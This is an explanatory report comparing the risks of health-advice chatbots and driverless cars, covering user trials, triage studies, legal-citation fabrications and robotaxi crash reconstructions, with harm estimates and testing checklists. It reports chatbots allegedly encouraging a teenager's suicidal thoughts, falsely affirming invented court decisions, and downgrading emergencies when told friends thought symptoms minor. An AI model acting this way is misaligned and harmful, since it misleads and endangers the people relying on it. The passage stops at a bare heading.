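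People often confuse this product with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate system that IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in 2013. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), it was meant to help doctors advise lung cancer and leukaemia patients and match them with clinical trials by analysing their records. MD Anderson put it on hold after spending $62.1 million, according to a University of Texas audit cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The trade magazine CIO reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. The auditors reviewed only contracts and purchasing, not the quality of the system's advice.

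In June 2022 Francisco Partners (2022), a private equity firm, completed its purchase of healthcare data and analytics assets from IBM's Watson Health division and renamed the business Merative. Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, gave the reported price as more than $1 billion and noted that IBM kept the core Watson technology. The sale shows that the venture disappointed IBM commercially, but it isn't evidence that the advice hurt anyone.

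### People do worse than the system alone

Watson for Oncology advised doctors, who could recognise a bad recommendation, whereas chatbots give medical advice to people who may not. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that measured how much such people gain from the advice. The trial used general-purpose language models, but only for this single task.

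Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that each patient might have. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Most participants worked through two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

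Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full scenarios with no person involved. The table compares those results with the models' answers to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, tested alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | Chose the best course of action, tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
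| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the best course of action. The control group gave the best course of action about as often as the chatbot groups and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

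The exchange broke down in two places. First, some of the information never reached the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message left out facts the model needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and these models didn't ask enough of them.

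The rest of the loss came after the model replied. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' answers included one. So in at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

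The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, it recommended the Australian emergency number to a person in Britain. Some participants judged the advice by its tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Unlike Watson's question marks, a chatbot's tone doesn't indicate how likely its answer is to be right.

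Ordinary tests would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

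The University of Oxford's press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, as warning that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial supports a narrower conclusion, because chatbot users were worse at naming the condition but no worse at deciding what to do, which matters more for a patient's safety. The participants were also healthy people acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache might describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened.

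### Would newer models change the result?

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models were old by the time the results appeared. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking users for missing facts. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical exams but were unsure whether their users would do better. Most later studies tested models without users, so they can't settle that question.

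Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases. Given the full case, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models were poor at listing the possible diagnoses early on, when little is known. A worried person is most likely to ask at that stage.

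OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports an early test of its triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), using 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 different conditions. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were nearly 12 times higher when the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

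*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), by another team, argues that part of this failure came from how the original researchers asked their questions. In its first experiment, newer models from several companies chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in a restrictive, exam-like format and 70.1% when the questions resembled a patient's own message. That experiment changed several things at once, so the team ran a second one with the original 60 cases, changing one thing at a time. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how urgent a case really was, rather than what the model had advised. The format explains some of the errors, but a system that gets three in ten cases wrong still needs a safeguard.

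A November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that GPT-5.5 performed best of three models, but all three made major safety errors and underestimated the urgency of some cases, especially acute ones.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is the largest recent trial with real users. Researchers offered it to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment were more likely to feel ready for it than people who used an ordinary chatbot, and clinicians rated their conversations as more complete. This suggests a system can fix some of the communication problems in the earlier trial by leading the conversation. But the control group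 also used a chatbot, and people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision.

None of these later studies repeats the crucial comparison between people with a chatbot and people without one. The 2024 result probably overstates the problem for the best current models, which give better answers to begin with, but no one will know by how much until the trial is run again.

### Long conversations and invented citations

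Some people talk to a chatbot for months, and it can influence their beliefs gradually rather than in one answer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had separately acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A test that starts a new conversation for every question can't detect this problem.

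Invented legal citations are a simpler case, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a court decision exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

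The count can't provide an error rate because it includes only fabrications that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. It does show that even an easy check gives no protection when people skip it, as some trained professionals with a duty to be accurate did. It also shows why asking the same system again is a poor way to check its first answer.

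### Testing the person and the system together

Accuracy on exam questions can rule a system out, but it can't show that the system is safe to use. For that, the developer or operator has to test it with the people who will rely on it. A reasonable procedure, which borrows heavily from Bean and colleagues, would go as follows:

1. Write down what the system is for and who will use it. Recruit people from that group. If patients will use it, doctors are no substitute, and neither is another language model.
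2. Collect realistic questions in users' own words, including vague ones, ones with irrelevant details and ones that leave out something important. Include rare emergencies, even if this makes them more common in the test than in life.
3. Have independent experts agree on the right action for each case before anyone sees the system's output. Drop or mark the cases on which they can't agree.
4. Randomly assign participants to use either the system or whatever they would use without it. Run the system alone on the same cases as well.
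5. Save the conversations and record whether the user supplied the necessary facts, whether the system gave the right answer and whether the user acted on it. In some of the simulated cases, insert a wrong answer on purpose and count how many people reject it. This gives a direct estimate of the catch rate.
6. Count dangerous mistakes separately from harmless ones. Sending a healthy person to hospital wastes time and money, but keeping someone with a brain haemorrhage at home can kill them.
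7. Include some long conversations, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model or when the system gains tools that let it do more than answer.

Suppose the system alone chooses the right action in 90% of cases, people without it in 45% and people with it in 50%. The benefit to users is 5 percentage points. They could gain another 40 if a better design helped them do as well as the system does alone, and the operator can use the saved conversations to decide where to start. If people with the system make fewer mistakes overall but miss more emergencies, the operator shouldn't release it based on the average alone.

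Questions outside the operating domain need their own score, because the system should usually decline to answer them. A tester might ask a cancer-advice system about a type of cancer it doesn't cover, or ask a drug-dose system designed only for adults about a child. The system passes if it declines and says where to get help. The tester should then check what the participant does next, since a person who ignores the warning, or rewords the question until the system answers, is no safer than if it had answered at first. The tester also has to count refusals of questions the system should have answered, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score, and because users learn to ignore warnings from a system that refuses too often.

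## Judging a vehicle on public roads

A driverless car acts on its output without anyone checking it first. To judge one, an assessor has to know how the software turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and how much time is left to correct a step that goes wrong. Investigators have reconstructed two crashes in enough detail to follow, one in Arizona in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023.

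### The driving loop

Driving software repeats five steps many times a second, and an error at any of them can end in a collision.

1. Sense. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) register that something is there. If a parked van hides a child, or a person lies too close to the bumper for the sensors to see, the car carries on as if the road were clear.
2. Classify. The software labels each object as a vehicle, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something unknown. A wrong label leads to wrong expectations, since a car in the next lane will probably stay there and a person on foot may not.
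3. Predict. The software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. If it predicts that a pedestrian will stand still and she keeps walking, the car doesn't slow down for her.
4. Plan. It picks a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions. The plan can be bad even when the predictions are good, for example if the car passes a row of stopped vehicles too fast.
5. Act. The brakes and steering carry out the plan, and weak or late braking can still spoil it.

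One bad pass through the loop rarely matters, because the next pass can correct it a fraction of a second later. But the car keeps moving in the meantime. Many errors cause harm by delaying the right response, so an assessor can compare very different errors by how many metres the car travels during each delay.

### What a second of delay costs

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

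where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the rate at which they slow the car. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with a delay of 1.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car covers 27 metres before it starts to slow and another 23 metres while braking, or about 50 metres in all.

The 1.5 seconds is a response time for human drivers. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, used it in an analysis that Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, filed with California regulators. Most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within that time, but take 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night.

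One more second of delay adds 18 metres to the stopping distance, for a total of 68. With the shorter delay, the car stops just in front of a pedestrian 50 metres away, but with the longer one it has only 5 metres left for braking and hits her at about 35 mph.

Speed affects both parts of the formula. At 20 mph, the same delay and braking need only 19 metres.

Computers can react much faster than people, which companies often cite as a reason to expect driverless cars to be safer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that good sensors and quick reactions only make safety possible, because the car must also recognise what it has detected and predict what will happen next. In the Arizona crash, the software took 4.4 seconds after detecting a pedestrian to recognise an emergency.

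### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

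| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
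| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Driver takes the wheel |

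The sensors detected the woman from about 107 metres away, nearly twice the distance a car at that speed needs to stop, even with a delay of 1.5 seconds. But the software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Without that record, it couldn't tell that she was walking steadily across the road. The software also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, but if it had kept her labelled as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her movement.

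The next failure was in how the software planned its braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software delayed braking for one second whenever a hazard seemed to need braking harder than 7 m/s². During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the driver was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the driver. If braking within the limit could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

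A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at a full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, so removing the one-second pause alone would have done little. After the crash Uber removed the pause, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up and allowed the car to brake hard to soften an impact.

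The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to resolve conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory brake on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its radars, so it could probably have kept the factory brake on from the start.

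That left the driver to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, which was probably enough to prevent the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

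About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed one of the software's backups. Uber had also disabled another. The last backup was the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. During that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

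She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

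Exponent calculated that the last useful moment for the car to command full braking was 0.78 seconds before contact, exactly when the woman landed. It concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objected that the car had plenty of earlier warning. It had tracked the woman as she stopped in a traffic lane, and 4.8 seconds before hitting her it was already predicting paths for her and the Nissan that could collide. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

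Koopman's argument is the stronger one as far as the software is concerned. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a car that responded to the first impact would have had 2.1 seconds to order full braking. A human driver who needed 2 to 3 seconds to react would have had little chance, but a computer should react faster.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath it. Then, one-twentieth of a second later, it set off again. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to choose between staying still and pulling out of traffic after a collision, depending on what the car had hit, where and how severely. It made the wrong choice for two reasons:

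- Just before impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a blow to the side instead of the front. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the response was to pull over to the outermost lane.
- The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

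The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, with her legs in view of one of its cameras the whole time. It stopped only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car was pulling over to stop safely, which makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit it but is very dangerous for someone trapped underneath. Koopman concluded that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone under it, and that a short wait for a remote assistant is worth the disruption. Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

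He suspected that public anger about stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. Cruise did face that pressure, but its effect on the company is conjecture. Staying still can also be dangerous, as when a stopped car blocks an ambulance, so automatically stopping would not be enough either.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. Even at a rate of one in 10 million, a fleet would have about a 60% chance of driving that far without such a collision. Cruise could not rely on road experience to reveal the fault, so someone had to think of testing what the car would do with a person underneath it.

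The company also handled the aftermath badly. In meetings with regulators the next day, its staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025). NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of them with injuries.

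### Santa Monica and the construction zones, 2026

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now faces similar questions on a larger scale. On the morning of 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March, describes the collision. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, which had nobody aboard, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but the area near its right headlight hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

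The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, which is close to what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise crash.

The car may have been unable to avoid this collision at that speed. If it took half a second to detect the girl and start braking, then slowed at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph. It could not have stopped in time if she came into view closer than that. From 10 mph, it would have needed less than 4 metres. She had also crossed most of the car's width before it hit her, so slightly earlier braking might have let her get past. In March the NTSB did not publish the distance at which she became visible or the speed at impact, and it had not yet determined a probable cause.

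It is therefore still unclear whether 17 mph was too fast. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. An estimated 3,067 vehicles had the same driving system, so they would probably all share any lack of caution near schools.

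The construction-zone failures are harder to excuse. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places. A rider had said that a robotaxi drove through an active freeway work zone (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

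A closed ramp doesn't appear suddenly, so too little stopping distance is an unlikely reason for a vehicle to enter one. The sensors might miss a barrier, the software might treat a row of cones as something to steer around, or the planned route might rely on a map that shows the ramp as open. Each fault would need a different repair.

Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That fraction helps an assessor judge the overall risk, but not whether a particular fault will recur. The cars also meet more unfamiliar situations as the service grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars in 15 American cities that kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

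### Telling the causes apart

After a crash, a developer may say that the car couldn't detect the hazard, that nobody could have foreseen the situation, or that no driver could have stopped. The table shows whether those explanations fit the five events.

| Event | Did the sensors pick up the hazard in time? | Was the response suitable? | Could the car have avoided the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | No, the software misclassified her and held back the brakes | Yes |
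| San Francisco, impact | Yes, the car tracked her before the Nissan hit her | No, the software ignored the danger in the next lane | Probably, if it had reacted to the first impact |
| San Francisco, dragging | In part, a camera showed her legs | No, the car pulled over | Yes, by staying still |
| Santa Monica | Not yet established | It braked, but its speed is in question | Not yet established |
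| Construction zones | Not established | No, the cars drove in | Almost certainly |

The Tempe crash was mainly a failure of perception, broadly defined to include classification. The remedy is better recognition and more caution while recognition is uncertain. If the software changes an object's classification from vehicle to bicycle to unknown within three seconds, that is a good reason to slow down, even if it never identifies the object.

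The Cruise car hitting the woman is the best example of a situation that the designers did not foresee. Its software identified her and the Nissan correctly but had no response to the danger of a collision between them. Even after the crash, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". A developer should plan for a person ending up somewhere unexpected, even if it can't list every way that could happen.

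An assessor should be sceptical when a company says it could not have foreseen a hazard. Uber's software made no allowance for people who cross mid-block, but Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for them. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company knew about the hazard and relied on the driver to deal with it.

"Unavoidable" also needs a qualification, because the calculation takes the car's speed as given, and the software set that speed. If a car can't stop within the distance it can see, the mistake may have been driving too fast several seconds before anyone stepped into the road.

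### What to ask before a vehicle carries the public

These questions are for a regulator, a city or anyone else who has to decide whether a vehicle is ready. The developer should support its answers with test results and driving records, since a safeguard it describes may not work.

1. Can the car stop within the distance it can see? Measure how far away it recognises a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, and how long it then takes to brake. Put those figures into the stopping formula at the highest speed the developer wants to allow. If the car needs 70 metres and recognises people at 50, it has to drive more slowly.
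2. What does it do when it can't identify something? It should keep the object's history when the label changes, and slow down if the object might enter its path.
3. How does it drive where people may be hidden? Test it beside queues of stopped cars, near schools and next to a stopped school bus, and check whether it slows before anyone appears.
4. Has the developer tested people who break the rules, and crashes between other road users? Engineers should not be able to drop a case because it sounds far-fetched. An outsider should add some cases that the developer has not seen.
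5. Does anything limit or delay emergency braking? Ask for every such limit and the reason for it. If the developer has switched off a factory safety system, it should show that the replacement performs at least as well in the same tests.
6. If a person is the backup, how much time does that person get? An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact is useless. The developer should state when the person can first know that something is wrong and how long a response takes.
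7. What happens after a collision? Place a dummy under the car, hide it from some of the sensors and give the car a map with an error in it. The car should stay where it is until the software or a remote assistant has established that nobody is underneath. Somebody should also have the clear duty to call an ambulance, which a bystander did in the Cruise case.
8. How does the car recognise the edge of its operating domain? Close a ramp that its map shows as open, or flood part of a test road. It should stop or take another route before it enters, and the place where it stops should not create a new danger.
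9. What has already gone wrong? Ask for near misses as well as crashes, and for complete recordings instead of selected clips. For each event, the developer should be able to identify the step of the loop that failed, what it changed, and how the new software performs when it replays the same scene.

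## How the two risks differ

A chatbot that answers health questions and a fleet of driverless cars are useful to compare because both already serve the public on a large scale, but the chatbot is contained while the cars act in the physical world. The table leaves out deliberate misuse.

| | Health answering system | Driverless cars on public roads |
|---|---|---|
| Time between error and harm | Usually hours to months, sometimes less in an emergency | Usually a few seconds at most |
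| Must a person act first? | Yes, someone has to follow the advice, or stay at home because of it | No |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the person who asked, sometimes a child or another relative | Passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists |
| Did they agree to the risk? | The person who asked did in part, the relative did not | Passengers did in part, everyone else did not |
| Worst single event | One wrong answer usually harms one person | One crash can kill several people |
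| People one fault can reach | Everyone whose question triggers it, possibly millions | Everyone near a car with that software, in a fleet of thousands |
| Tracing harm to the system | Hard, often impossible | Usually easy |

### Slow and hidden, or sudden and visible

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He then went to a hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

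A friend or a pharmacist could have stopped him at any point in three months, whereas the Cruise car hit the woman in San Francisco less than a second after she landed in front of it. But a long delay helps only if someone who knows better hears about the plan, and apparently nobody did.

Some wrong answers leave much less time to catch the mistake. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 28 of the 33 responses that underrated an emergency concerned an asthma attack heading towards respiratory failure. A patient who waited a day or two, as advised, might not survive. The system recognised textbook emergencies, so someone who tested it on obvious cases would have been reassured.

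Users choose to ask a chatbot, but not always freely. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a March poll in which 19% of Americans who had used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason. When Live Science covered the bromide case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI referred the reporter to its terms of service. Accepting such terms is weak evidence of consent because users can't know how often the answers are wrong.

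A question-answering system can put people at risk who never asked it anything. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria and 9% in Pakistan concerned a dependant. Driverless cars put many more non-users at risk, because everyone who uses the street is exposed.

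A single crash can kill everyone in two cars, while a single wrong answer rarely harms anyone outside one household. But when every copy of a system shares a fault, a chatbot can put far more people at risk than a fleet of cars. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). If an update made a chatbot slightly too reassuring about chest pain, people would die in separate homes over several weeks, and each death would look like an ordinary heart attack.

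Crashes are much easier to trace. American rules require Waymo to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, and the cars record what happened, so outsiders can use evidence to argue about blame. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviews 45 crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel and had nothing to do with the driving software.

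By contrast, the doctors who treated the bromide patient never saw his conversation and will never know what ChatGPT told him. They could only ask an old version a similar question, and it suggested bromide without a specific health warning. Even a reviewer who has the conversation can miss the danger. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used another AI model to rate the answers, first alone and then alongside what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe alone were rated unsafe once the model had that history. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer.

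### The harm formula for both systems

The example below uses the harm formula, N × p × (1 − c) × s, to estimate weekly serious injuries from a service that answers a million health questions a day and from a fleet that drives four million miles a week. Waymo's fleet drove that many miles a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The example assumes that the fleet is as safe as Waymo's was over 271 million driverless miles.

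| Input | Answering service | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| N | 7 million questions (assumed) | 4 million miles (assumed) |
| p | 1% of answers are dangerous (assumed) | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles (measured) |
| c | 90% (assumed) | 0, because the record counts only crashes that nobody prevented |
| s | One serious injury per 1,000 dangerous answers that people follow (assumed) | One serious-injury crash per 67 injury crashes (measured) |
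| Expected harm | 7 serious injuries a week | 0.04 serious-injury crashes a week, or about two a year |

On these assumptions, the answering service does about 175 times as much serious harm as the fleet, although no single event would make the news. The fleet has 2.7 injury crashes a week, and people notice them even though nearly all are minor.

The 1% error rate is lower than several published estimates:

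- Doctors rated between 5% and 13% of the answers from four older chatbots unsafe in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025).
- In July 2026, respiratory specialists found major safety errors in 3.3% of GPT-5.5's answers and 10% of Grok 4.1's, as reported in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. A third of their questions described emergencies, a far higher share than a real service would receive.
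- The AI judge that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used gave 4.4% to 6.0% of real health conversations the worst of seven safety scores, depending on the country.

None of these figures is an injury rate, and the way researchers ask the question can change the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, six models underrated the same four emergencies in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter in an exam format, but in 50% when they replied in prose. Every prose reply that underrated an emergency had told the patient to see someone that day, which the scoring scale counted as too late. Anyone who uses the formula for an answering system should therefore label p as an assumption and try several values.

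The ranking would stay the same even if these guesses were far off. The two systems would do equal harm only if one in 175,000 of the dangerous answers that people follow led to a serious injury, instead of the assumed one in 1,000. The gap comes mainly from the difference in risk per question and per mile, which is an assumed one serious injury per million questions against about one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles. The volumes are similar, at seven million questions and four million miles.

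Both totals include harm that the system didn't cause. Waymo's figures cover crashes regardless of fault, and some people who follow bad advice would have made the same mistake without it. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot were no worse at choosing what to do than people without one. The formula also leaves out harm prevented, so it can't show whether either system does more harm than good.

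### What happens when the catch rate changes

The next table changes only the answering service's catch rate.

| Catch rate | Dangerous answers people follow each week | Serious injuries a week |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 3,500 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 7,000 | 7 |
| 58% | 29,400 | 29 |

The last row uses a figure from KFF. Among Americans who had asked AI about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a professional, so at most 58% gave one a chance to correct a wrong answer. The 58% stands in for a catch rate that nobody has measured well for ordinary users. It is imprecise because some patients see a doctor too late or never mention what the chatbot told them, while others ignore the chatbot without seeing anyone. Between the top and bottom rows, the harm rises 42-fold with no change to the model.

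Supervision of this kind hardly reduces the risk from the driverless fleet. Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so they have little chance of stopping an error that leads to a crash within seconds. Even if they caught 10% of such errors, they would prevent one serious-injury crash about every five years. To reduce the harm much further, the developer has to improve the software, lower the cars' speed or restrict where they go.

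This is true only because nobody is driving. Suppose a fleet of cars with driver assistance covers the same four million miles a week, and its software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, or 400 times a week. If drivers catch 99% of these mistakes, four get through each week, but if they catch only 95%, 20 do. The risk from a car with a driver can therefore depend on supervision as much as the risk from a chatbot does, and the driver has far less time to catch a mistake.

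### Systems that cross the line

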